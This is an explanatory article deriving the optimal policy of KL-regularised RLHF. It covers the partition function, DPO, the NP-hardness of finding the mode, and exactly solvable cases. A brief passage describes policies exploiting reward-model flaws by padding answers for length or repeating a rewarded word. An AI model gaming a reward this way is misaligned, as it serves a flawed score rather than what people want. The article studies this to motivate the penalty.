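# The closed-form optimal policy of KL-regularised RLHF, and when it can be sampled

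## The objective and the formula that solves it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give responses people prefer. Developers use human judgements to fit a reward model that scores responses. They then train the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. When the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as it usually is, this problem has an exact solution. The solution gives each response a probability equal to the starting model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the response's reward, then divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant is a sum over every response the model could give. For ordinary text that sum has far too many terms to compute, which makes it hard to sample responses from the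 solution even though its formula is simple.

### Policies, reward models and the reference policy

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from them. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is therefore a policy π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces y given x. The actions can be single tokens or whole responses. Whole responses are simpler here because the reward model scores only complete responses.

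*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then use it to generate pairs of responses to the same prompt, human labellers mark the response they prefer in each pair, and developers train a reward model r(x, y) to predict those choices from the prompt x and response y. Labellers are usually assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which they prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). A labeller would therefore prefer y₁ 62% of the time if its reward were 0.5 higher than that of y₂, and 73% of the time if it were 1 higher. The reward model is often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

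Rewards can also come from a checker that marks an answer as correct or incorrect, rather than from human comparisons. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that its training objective has the same form.

In the last phase of the pipeline, training starts from the fine-tuned model. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy π_ref, and the penalty measures how far the trained policy has moved from it.

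### Why the objective contains a penalty

Suppose training maximised only expected reward, which is the average of the responses' scores weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best policy returns a highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They report that researchers have observed it as a loss of fluency and variety in tasks including translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation. Even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still repeat one response.

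Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for wanting only the best output when a person asks for a translation. They still defend a full distribution because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and because the single most probable output is often poor. The second reason is weaker here, since it concerns the most probable output rather than the one with the highest reward.

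The other reason for a penalty is that the reward model makes errors. Labellers judged text from a particular distribution, and Rafailov and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. Zhao (2026) gives the example of length in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If annotators often prefer detailed answers to terse ones, the reward model may learn that length predicts preference, and a policy trained hard against that reward model will pad its answers. This argument is independent of the one from collapse, because it would apply even to a developer who wanted exactly one answer per prompt.

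The KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the log of the probability ratio. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π || π_ref),

where β > 0 is the penalty strength. β acts as a price, in units of reward per nat. Its size means something only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

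A small example has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and β = 0.25. The reference policy is least likely to produce C, the response with the highest reward. Sampling from the reference policy gives an expected reward of 0.175 with no KL penalty, so its objective value is also 0.175. A policy that always returns C has a reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/0.05) = 2.996 nats, so its objective value is 1 − 0.25 × 2.996 = 0.251. The optimal policy lies between these two.

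### Deriving the optimal policy

The policy may choose a distribution for each prompt without affecting any other prompt, so one can solve the problem for a single x and drop x from the notation. The derivation needs no calculus. Begin by writing the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), and collect everything under one log:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

This looks like a KL divergence with a minus sign and a factor of β, except that the quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) in the denominator do not sum to one. Their sum is the normalising constant, or partition function,

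Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z turns them into a genuine probability distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now substitute Z π*(y) for the denominator. The factor Z leaves the sum as a constant, because the probabilities π(y) add up to one, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The first term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. (Since log u ≤ u − 1, the sum of π(y) log(π*(y)/π(y)) is at most the sum of π*(y) − π(y), which is at most zero.) So π* maximises the objective, and no other policy does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) rewrites the objective as these two terms for a countable set of responses and remarks that the general case follows from the same identity.

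For the three responses, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, e² = 7.389 and e⁴ = 54.598. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 1.847 and 2.730, so Z = 5.277 and π* = (0.133, 0.350, 0.517). The optimal policy produces C about ten times as often as the reference policy, and A about a fifth as often. Its expected reward is 0.692 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.106 nats. The objective value is 0.692 − 0.25 × 1.106 = 0.416, which equals β log Z.

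Zhao reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero shows that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. This route is less direct because it also needs the objective to be concave, which ensures that the stationary point is a maximum. The adjusted reward of a response is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the fact that this quantity is the same for every response only under π*. In the example it is 0.416 for A, B and C. Standard RLHF training uses this adjusted reward as its learning signal, as Rafailov and colleagues describe, so at the optimum the signal does not favour any response over another.

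Solving the same equation for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, which is the basis of direct preference training.

### The conditions

The maximisation runs over all probability distributions on responses. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, shared across all prompts, and Korbak and colleagues point out that it may be unable to represent π*. The rewritten objective still ranks the policies the network can represent by their divergence from π*, which is why KL-regularised training counts as a form of variational inference.

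Z must also be finite. It always is when there are finitely many responses and the rewards are finite. With infinitely many responses, an upper bound on the reward is enough. Z can be infinite if responses have no maximum length and the reward grows with length. Suppose the reference policy stops with probability 0.01 after each token, and the reward rises by a fixed amount c per token. Each extra token multiplies the probability of reaching that length by 0.99 and the response's weight by exp(c/β), so the sum diverges once c/β reaches about 0.01. At β = 0.25, a slope of 0.0026 per token is enough. The objective then has no maximum, because ever longer responses increase it without limit. A cap on response length prevents this, though a reward model that scores longer responses higher will still pull the optimum towards the cap.

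A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimal policy. Any policy that gave it positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference, which no finite reward could offset. Some derivations, such as the one in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), assume that the reference probability is positive for every response. Zhao observes that neural language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, but that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens set some of these small probabilities to exactly zero. If the reference policy includes such a rule, the optimal policy also gives the excluded responses zero probability, whatever their reward.

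The derivation holds for a reward from any source. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, stress that it does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption and that the form of the solution comes from the KL term. They also use the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Optimising a reward r plus a weighted safety score λg therefore gives the same policy as optimising r first and then optimising λg with the resulting policy as the reference. In the three-response case, two successive rounds with the same reward at β = 0.5 give the optimal policy for β = 0.25. A developer who runs RLHF again on an already optimised model, with that model as the reference, therefore compounds the exponential weights even if β stays the same.

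Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes Z but not π*, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds even if the amount differs between prompts. If A, B and C scored 10, 10.5 and 11, Z would be larger by a factor of e⁴⁰ and the probabilities would stay at 0.133, 0.350 and 0.517. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, which leaves this shift undetermined, so a large Z alone is not evidence that the responses are good.

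### What any other policy loses

Since the divergence cannot be negative, the best attainable value of the objective is β log Z, and every policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π || π*). The reference policy's value of 0.175 is 0.241 below the optimum of 0.416, and this gap is 0.25 times its divergence from π*, 0.963 nats. The policy that always returns C, the top-scoring answer, falls short by 0.165, or 0.25 times log(1/0.517), so it does better on this objective than the reference policy with no optimisation.

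The divergence is averaged over the responses that π produces, so it heavily penalises π for giving responses to which π* assigns almost no probability. The penalty for leaving out responses that π* would sometimes give is much smaller. For example, the policy that always returns C omits nearly half of the optimal policy's probability, but its objective value is only 0.165 below the optimum.

The equality also holds for sequential decision problems, where the shortfall is β times a divergence between distributions over whole trajectories (Liu, 2026, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*). Liu concludes that coming within ε of the best value is equivalent to matching the optimal policy to within ε/β nats. At β = 0.25, a tolerance of 0.01 in the objective allows 0.04 nats, and a smaller β allows more.

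### Strong and weak penalties

With the reference policy and the rewards fixed, changing β moves the optimal policy along a path from the reference policy to the top-scoring response.

| β | Optimal probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from the reference policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.688, 0.258, 0.054 | 0.183 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.561, 0.330, 0.109 | 0.274 | 0.052 |
| 0.25 | 0.133, 0.350, 0.517 | 0.692 | 1.106 |
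| 0.1 | 0.001, 0.033, 0.967 | 0.983 | 2.793 |

As β grows, the exponential factors approach 1 and the optimal policy approaches π_ref. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma implies that the reference policy falls short of the optimal objective value by at most 1/(8β), and Liu proves a counterpart for problems with many steps. At β = 10 the bound is 0.0125 and the true shortfall in the example is 0.004, so a developer could use the reference model unchanged with almost no loss in the objective.

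As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce. If several responses tie, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. The divergence approaches the negative log of the total reference probability of these top-scoring responses, here log 20, or 2.996 nats.

Strengthening optimisation by lowering β can first raise and then lower the probability of a response with an intermediate reward. B's probability rises as β falls from 10, peaks at about 0.40 near β = 0.38, and then falls as C becomes more likely. A slight reduction in β makes a response more likely as long as its reward is above the policy's current expected reward. B's reward is 0.5, so B becomes less likely once the expected reward exceeds 0.5.

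### Where the formula came from

The formula is much older than language models. In statistical mechanics, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. In the RLHF version, reward replaces negative energy, β replaces temperature, and the reference policy gives each state a prior weight. The names Gibbs policy and partition function come from statistical mechanics, and *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* still writes its derivation in terms of energies. The symbol β can be confusing because physicists use it for inverse temperature, and some papers on language models do the same.

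Control theory and reinforcement learning used the same mathematics before RLHF did. Liu traces the treatment of control as probabilistic inference to Todorov in 2009, Rawlik and colleagues in 2012 and Levine in 2018. Peters and colleagues introduced relative entropy policy search in 2010, which improves a policy in steps and limits the KL divergence of each step. In *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) apply a step of this kind to simulated robots. In each situation they draw N actions from the current policy, estimate the value of each, and reweight them to raise the average value without exceeding a fixed divergence. Each action's new weight is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature. The divergence limit replaces a chosen β, and a small optimisation problem finds the temperature that matches the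 limit.

The approach reached language models through work by Jaques and colleagues, who called it conservative fine-tuning in 2017 and KL-control in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward model fitted to human preferences in 2019, and this became the RLHF recipe. Papers differ on whom they credit for the formula. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits Peters and Schaal in 2007 and Go and colleagues in 2023, while *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* credits the underlying identity to Richemond and Maginnis in 2017.

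### The number of terms in the sum

In the robot experiments, the normalising sum ran over only the N actions the learner had just drawn, so it took few additions. The optimal policy of RLHF requires a sum over every response the reference policy could give. The numerator of the formula is easy to compute for any one response, using the token probabilities from the language model and the score from the reward model. But drawing from π* directly, as one would from the table for A, B and C, requires the weights of all the responses. Zhao therefore treats the theorem as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective, and warns against reading it as an instruction to enumerate responses. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), the task is to approximate the optimal policy using what a developer does have, which is draws from the reference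 policy and evaluations of the reward.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^T responses of length T, and Z has a term for each. For V = 50,000, that is about 10^47 terms for responses of ten tokens and about 10^470 for responses of a hundred tokens, roughly a short paragraph.

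## Which uses of the formula need the normalising constant

Whether the size of this sum is an obstacle depends on how a developer wants to use the optimal policy. Z cancels when answering some questions about π*. Finding the most probable response under π* doesn't require Z either, but it is still hard.

| What one wants from π* | What it takes | Role of Z |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier one response is than another, for the same prompt | Two reference probabilities and two rewards | Cancels |
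| How often a labeller would prefer one response to another | Both responses' probabilities under π* and π_ref | Cancels |
| Which of two policies is closer to π* | An estimate of each policy's objective value | Cancels |
| The most probable response | A search over all responses | Irrelevant |
| The probability of a given response | Its reference probability, its reward and Z | Needed |
| A sample | Z and a pass through the responses, or a method that avoids both | Depends on the method |

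### Comparisons

For two responses to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = ( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) exp( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β ).

In the three-response example at β = 0.25, C is (0.05/0.70) × e⁴ = 3.9 times as likely as A. Calculating this ratio requires no information about B.

Comparing two policies doesn't require Z either. Every policy's objective value is β log Z minus β times its divergence from π*, so the β log Z term cancels when one value is subtracted from another. The policy that always returns C scores 0.251 and the reference policy scores 0.175, so the first is closer to π* by 0.076/0.25, or about 0.30 nats. Calculating how far either one is from π* does require Z. Without Z, a developer who watches the objective rise during training can tell that the policy is approaching π*, but not how far it still has to go.

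### How Z cancels in Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a policy on labelled pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the earlier expression for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, in which β log Z(x) cancels. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

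σ( β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

Rafailov and colleagues replace π* in this expression with a trainable policy π_θ, where θ are the network's parameters, and adjust θ to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Everything in the expression is a probability that a language model can compute for a given response.

In the example, β log(π*/π_ref) is 0.584 for C and 0.084 for B. Each value is β log Z = 0.416 below the true reward. Their difference is still 0.5, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers C to B is 62%, the same as with the original rewards.

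The trained policy needs no separate normalising constant, because a language model's token probabilities already sum to one at each step. If the reward is defined as β log(π_θ/π_ref), the reference probabilities cancel in Z(x), leaving the total probability of all responses under π_θ, which is 1. DPO therefore searches only among reward functions for which Z(x) = 1. This restriction excludes no reward's optimal policy, because subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward makes its normalising constant 1 without changing its optimal policy.

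Whether the normalising constant cancels depends on the form of the data. It also cancels in rankings of several responses to one prompt if labellers choose each next-best response with probability proportional to exp(r), because it multiplies every term by the same factor. It does not cancel when a rater judges one response alone. If raters approved of a response with probability σ(r), they would approve of C 73% of the time, but leaving out β log Z would give a prediction of 64%. A comparison between answers to different prompts also leaves the difference between two constants in the formula.

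### Probabilities and samples

The probability that π* returns C is 0.517, which is C's weight of 2.730 divided by Z. Computing such a probability exactly is at least as hard as computing Z, because dividing a response's weight by its probability gives Z. Computing the probability of a group of responses, such as the probability that π* refuses a request, also requires a second sum, over the weights in that group.

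The direct way to draw a sample is to pick a random number between 0 and Z and go through the responses, adding up their weights until the total passes that number. If the number is 3, the total reaches 0.700 after A, 2.547 after B and 5.277 after C, so the procedure returns C. Even if Z were known, the procedure would still have to go through the list of responses, which for text is far too long. Practical samplers such as rejection sampling avoid both computing Z and going through the list by starting from responses drawn from the reference policy.

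### The most probable response

A developer may want one response instead of a random draw, and an obvious candidate is the most probable response under π*, called its mode. Since Z divides every probability equally, it has no effect on which is largest. Taking logarithms gives the rule

mode of π* = the y that maximises log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β.

Finding the mode differs from choosing the response with the highest reward. In the example, C has the highest reward at every β, but the mode depends on β. A has a reward of 0, so its score under the rule is always log 0.70. B scores higher than A when 0.5/β exceeds log(0.70/0.25) = 1.030, so the mode changes from A to B as β falls below 0.486. C scores higher than B when 0.5/β exceeds log(0.25/0.05) = 1.609, so the mode changes from B to C as β falls below 0.311.

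At β = 0.4, the optimal policy π* assigns probabilities of 0.321, 0.400 and 0.279 to responses A, B and C. The reference policy's most probable response is A, the mode of π* is B, and the response with the highest reward is C. Sampling from π* would return A or C 60% of the time.

Some responses are not the mode for any β. If B's reward were 0.3 instead of 0.5, C would overtake A at β = 0.379, before B could overtake either of them. The mode rule would then never return B, although a sampler would return it fairly often because it would still have a substantial probability under π*.

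For real text, the rule also favours short responses. Suppose the reference policy assigns each token a log probability of about −1 on average. A 10-token response then has a log probability near −10, and a 100-token response near −100. At β = 0.25, the longer response would need a reward more than 22.5 higher to be more probable under π*. Samples from π* can still be long, because there are vastly more long responses than short ones and their small probabilities add up, so the mode can be a poor guide to what a policy usually produces.

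### Why finding the mode is hard

The mode rule can score any response but gives no way to find the one with the best score. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding the most probable complete sequence is NP-hard for a broad class of autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows of an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

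The theorem assumes that each model in the class has a description whose size is polynomial in the size of the problem, and that a computer can find any next-token probability exactly, as a rational number, in polynomial time. The model is part of the input, so an algorithm would have to work for every model in the class.

The proof builds a model around a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Deciding whether some setting of the variables makes such a formula true is a standard hard problem called satisfiability. The model first generates m bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, which represent a setting of the variables. If the setting makes the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it generates one of two filler tokens, with equal probability, and then stops. A complete sequence whose bits satisfy the formula has probability 2^−m, and any other complete sequence has half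 that. Anyone who could find the most probable sequence could therefore check whether its bits satisfy the formula, and so learn whether the formula has a solution.

The result carries over to π*. A reward that is the same for every response makes π* equal to π_ref, so a general method for finding the mode of π* would also find the mode of any reference policy. The reward alone can also make the problem hard. Suppose the reference policy writes m random bits and stops, and the reward is 1 if the bits satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. Finding the highest-reward response then means solving the formula, so maximising r alone, ignoring the reference probabilities, is just as hard in the worst case.

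By contrast, checking a proposed answer is easy. Pachet and Roy note that one can multiply a sequence's next-token probabilities and compare the product with a threshold. Finding the mode is also tractable for a finite-state Markov model, where the next token depends only on a summary of the past with a limited number of values. An algorithm can keep the most probable sequence that reaches each value and discard the others. A general autoregressive model may depend on every earlier token, so the same continuation can have different probabilities after two different prefixes, and the algorithm cannot safely discard either prefix. The same construction shows that computing the exact normalising constant is also hard for some simple conditions on the whole sequence.

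This is a worst-case theorem whose proof uses an artificial model, so it does not establish that the mode is hard to find for a particular trained language model on an ordinary prompt. Search can sometimes rule out many responses at once. A prefix is at least as probable as any response that begins with it, so if the reward has a known maximum r_max, no completion of the prefix can score above log π_ref(prefix) + r_max/β. Once the search finds a complete response that scores higher than this bound, it can drop the prefix. This works well when a short response has high probability, but if the best response found so far has a probability of e^−100, an enormous number of prefixes may remain.

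### Why the best token at each step is not enough

Language models often generate text by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes this and other decoding rules as ways of choosing the next-token distribution that maximises the expected score minus λ times a regulariser, where the scores come from the language model. With λ = 0, the solution puts all its probability on the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. If the regulariser is negative entropy, the solution gives each token a probability proportional to exp(score/λ), which is ordinary sampling at temperature λ. For three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0, greedy decoding always picks the first, while sampling at λ = 1 picks them with probabilities 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

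The mathematics is the same as for π*, but with single tokens as the actions and a uniform reference policy. The normalising sum has one term per token in the vocabulary, so it is quick to compute. However, solving the problem exactly at every step does not solve it for the whole response.

Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", the model chooses among four endings with equal probability, and after "b" there is only one. Greedy decoding starts with "a" and finishes with a response of probability 0.15, although the response that starts with "b" has probability 0.4. In Pachet and Roy's construction, the next-token probabilities are even less informative. They are 1/2 at each of the first m steps whether or not a bit leads to a solution, and the difference appears only after the model has written all the bits.

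The search is harder when the reward model scores only complete responses, because there is no reward to add to the first token's log probability. The correct first token is the one whose best completion has the highest log π_ref + r/β, and finding that completion is the original search problem. For the same reason, greedy decoding from a model trained to match π* perfectly could still miss the mode of π*.

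### Whether to sample at all

Even if sampling from π* were easy, a developer might prefer to return the best response every time. Korbak and colleagues object to treating this as the ideal. They regard fine-tuning as Bayesian inference, in which the reference policy is the prior over responses, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Fine-tuning then aims to approximate a target distribution, and they conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for this.

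In a blog post on the same argument, Korbak used an experiment that Khalifa and colleagues reported in 2021. A model received a reward of 1 for any text that contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Training on reward alone produced a model that repeated the word as often as it could, even though one mention was enough for the full reward. The optimal policy with a small β would have written roughly what the reference policy writes when it happens to mention Paris. The experiment is good evidence for a penalty but weaker evidence against maximising reward as such. Every text containing the word had the same reward, so a policy that wrote varied sentences would also have maximised reward, and the repetition must have come from the training process.

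Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, agreed with much of the post in the comments, but thought that in practice one should often aim for a deterministic policy, because "the optimal action is not random". In his view, the model should give the output that looks best given its beliefs. He saw staying close to the original distribution as "more of a hack" and preferred to capture what people actually want in the reward. He still valued the KL penalty during training, to keep the policy exploring and to stop it changing faster than the reward model can follow.

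The argument against randomising is older than RLHF. *Lawful Uncertainty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes experiments in which people predicted the colours of cards that came in random order, 70% of them blue. It explains that the best strategy is to predict blue every time, which is right 70% of the time. Predicting blue on a random 70% of trials and red on the rest would be right only 58% of the time. Likewise, if only expected reward counts, it is best to always return a top-scoring response. The KL term makes randomness optimal in RLHF, and the dispute is largely about whether that term represents something people want from the finished model.

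Christiano allowed an exception for systems that make several attempts at a problem without remembering earlier ones. Suppose exactly one of three answers is correct, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a checker can recognise it. Giving the most likely answer twice succeeds 50% of the time, two independent draws from those probabilities succeed 60% of the time, and trying the most likely answer and then the second most likely succeeds 80% of the time. Randomness therefore helps here, but less than coordinating the attempts. Christiano proposed asking for an answer that works given that the previous ones failed, which builds the value of variety into the objective.

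Ji and colleagues' Best-of-K decoder pursues a goal of this kind by adjusting the token probabilities to cover good alternatives within K samples, while a KL term keeps the probabilities close to the model's own. On the MATH500 benchmark at temperature 0.9, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 53.0% to 71.6%. The gains were largest at high temperatures, where ordinary sampling is unreliable. Much of the improvement may therefore come from correcting for the high temperature, so the result is not clear evidence that variety helped.

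Korbak replied to Christiano that a perfect reward model is unrealistic. Text written by people already reflects human knowledge and values, so a prior based on it can supply some of what the reward model misses. Another commenter argued that staying close to the data is a principled choice for a model meant to predict the world well, because the feedback then only conditions the original distribution. Both replies support using the reference policy, but they don't establish that the model's response should be random, since one could combine the prior and the reward into a single score for each response and return the top scorer.

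A better argument for randomness applies if the reward model's errors could take their worst form. Let δ(y) be the amount by which the reward model overestimates response y, and suppose the developer knows only that the average of exp(δ/β) under the reference policy is at most 1. This allows large overestimates only for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. By a standard duality for the KL divergence, the objective J(π) then equals the lowest expected true reward that π could receive. In the example, C's reward could be too high by up to 0.25 × log 20 = 0.749, so a policy that always returns C is guaranteed an expected true reward of only 0.251. The optimal policy is guaranteed 0.416, more than any policy that always gives the same response. Returning the best response is right if the developer can estimate each response's expected true reward, as Christiano's argument assumes,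 but a developer who can only bound the errors has a reason to sample.

Korbak thought the disagreement was about whether the model should make decisions or represent a distribution over texts. He granted that for a model that makes decisions, staying close to the original distribution may be useful only as a means to an end. Jacob Hilton, another commenter, expected the choice to matter little as long as training changed the policy only slightly, because any reasonable method of raising reward and limiting change could then work.

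## When the constant can be computed exactly

The sum for Z has one term per response, so it can be computed directly when there are few responses. In some larger problems, the terms share enough structure that a short calculation gives their total. The table lists four cases, where K is the number of options, d is the dimension of a continuous action, V is the vocabulary size, T is the response length in tokens, and S is the number of states in a Markov model.

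| Problem | Work to compute Z | Work per sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A list of K options | K reference probabilities and K rewards | At most one pass through the list |
| Gaussian reference policy, linear or concave quadratic reward | About d³ operations | One Gaussian draw |
| Independent tokens, reward that adds up over tokens | V terms | T draws from one table of V probabilities |
| Markov text, rewards on adjacent states | About T × S² operations | T draws, one per step |

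### Short lists of options

In a bandit problem, a learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a reward for it. A classifier similarly picks one of K labels. In both cases a program can compute π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) for every option, add up the results and divide each by the total, as in the three-response example. It can then draw an option from the resulting probabilities or take the most probable one. If the rewards are already in a table, this takes a fraction of a second even for a million options. If each reward requires a pass through a large neural network, those passes account for nearly all the computation.

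The exponentials can overflow. A reward of 10 at β = 0.01 gives e^1000, and the largest double-precision number is about e^709. Subtracting the highest reward from all the rewards before exponentiating avoids this, since a constant shift leaves π* unchanged.

Enumeration also works for a language model that must choose from a fixed list of answers. Suppose the reference policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" a probability of 0.10, and the other 0.60 to text not on the list. Renormalised over the list, the reference probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If the rewards are 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no" and β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. The unrestricted optimal policy would give the two answers the same probabilities, given that it chose one of them, so the rewards of unlisted text don't affect the result. If an answer has several possible wordings, the list must include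 all of them, or the answer's reference probability will be too low.

Sometimes only part of a response needs enumerating. If the reward depends only on the first token, a program can sum over the V possible first tokens, sample one, and then sample the rest from the reference policy. The last token can also be enumerated once all the earlier tokens are fixed. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) multiplied a language model's probabilities by the exponential of a learned score, which gives a distribution of the same form as π*. With a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, their normalising constant had about 10^188 terms. Given the first 39 tokens, however, they could compute the last token's probability exactly by going through all 50,096 possibilities. For earlier tokens they had to estimate the sums by sampling,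 and they used the exact last-token result to check those estimates.

### Gaussian reference policies

When actions are continuous, such as the force a robot applies at a joint, the sum becomes an integral. It has a closed form if the reference policy is Gaussian and the reward is linear or quadratic. Let the reference policy have mean μ and variance σ², and let the reward be r(y) = ay − cy²/2. Up to a constant, the logarithm of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is

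−(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + (ay − cy²/2)/β = −½ (1/σ² + c/β) y² + (μ/σ² + a/β) y + constant.

A Gaussian with mean m and variance s² has a log density of −y²/(2s²) + my/s² plus a constant. Matching the coefficients shows that the optimal policy is Gaussian, with

s² = 1 / (1/σ² + c/β) and m = s² (μ/σ² + a/β).

Its normalising constant is Z = (s/σ) exp( m²/(2s²) − μ²/(2σ²) ).

With a linear reward, c = 0, so the variance stays at σ² and the mean moves by aσ²/β. For a standard normal reference policy, a reward of r(y) = y and β = 0.5, the optimal policy has mean 2 and variance 1. Lowering β can move the mean arbitrarily far, but it doesn't narrow the distribution.

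The concave quadratic reward −(y − 2)²/2 peaks at y = 2 and corresponds to a = 2 and c = 1, apart from a constant. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy has mean 1.33 and variance 0.33, and at β = 0.1 it has mean 1.82 and variance 0.09. The mean is a weighted average of the reference mean and the reward's peak, with weights 1/σ² and c/β.

If the reward curves upwards, c is negative and the formula holds only when 1/σ² + c/β is positive. With a standard normal reference policy and a reward of y²/2, this requires β > 1. Otherwise, Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum.

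In d dimensions, a becomes a vector, c becomes a matrix C, and the inverse covariance matrix of the optimal policy is Σ⁻¹ + C/β, where Σ is the reference covariance matrix. Inverting this matrix takes about d³ operations. The calculation is also exact when the reference policy is a mixture of Gaussians. Each component changes as above, and its new weight is its old weight times its own Z, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. The number of operations is proportional to the number of components, so this helps only if there are few.

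### Linear and quadratic rewards with a diffusion model

Part of the Gaussian calculation also applies to image generators, whose distributions are far from Gaussian. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a denoiser network estimates the clean image from the noisy one. Because the noise is Gaussian, the probability of each clean image given the noisy one is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of a linear-quadratic function. If the reward r is also linear-quadratic, multiplying by exp(r/β) only changes the coefficients of that function.

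Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, use this fact to sample from the optimal policy without retraining the denoiser. Let u be the noisy image in suitably rescaled coordinates and τ the signal-to-noise ratio. For the reward a·y − c‖y‖²/2 with c ≥ 0, the denoiser for the optimal policy is

D*(u, τ) = D(u + a/β, τ + c/β),

where D is the original denoiser. Sampling takes the same number of denoiser evaluations as before, and no step computes Z.

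Few useful rewards are linear in an image's pixels, so Karczewski and colleagues applied the method to a representation of the image from CLIP, a network that converts images into vectors describing their content. On the ImageNet dataset, they trained a model to generate images and their representations together, and used a linear function of the representation to predict aesthetic quality. Moderate shifts matched the predicted quality of the best of 16 ordinary samples, using only the compute needed to generate one. The equation is exact only for a perfect denoiser, and a strong shift gives a trained denoiser inputs unlike those it was trained on. In their comparison, a method that used more compute produced more realistic images than strong shifts did.

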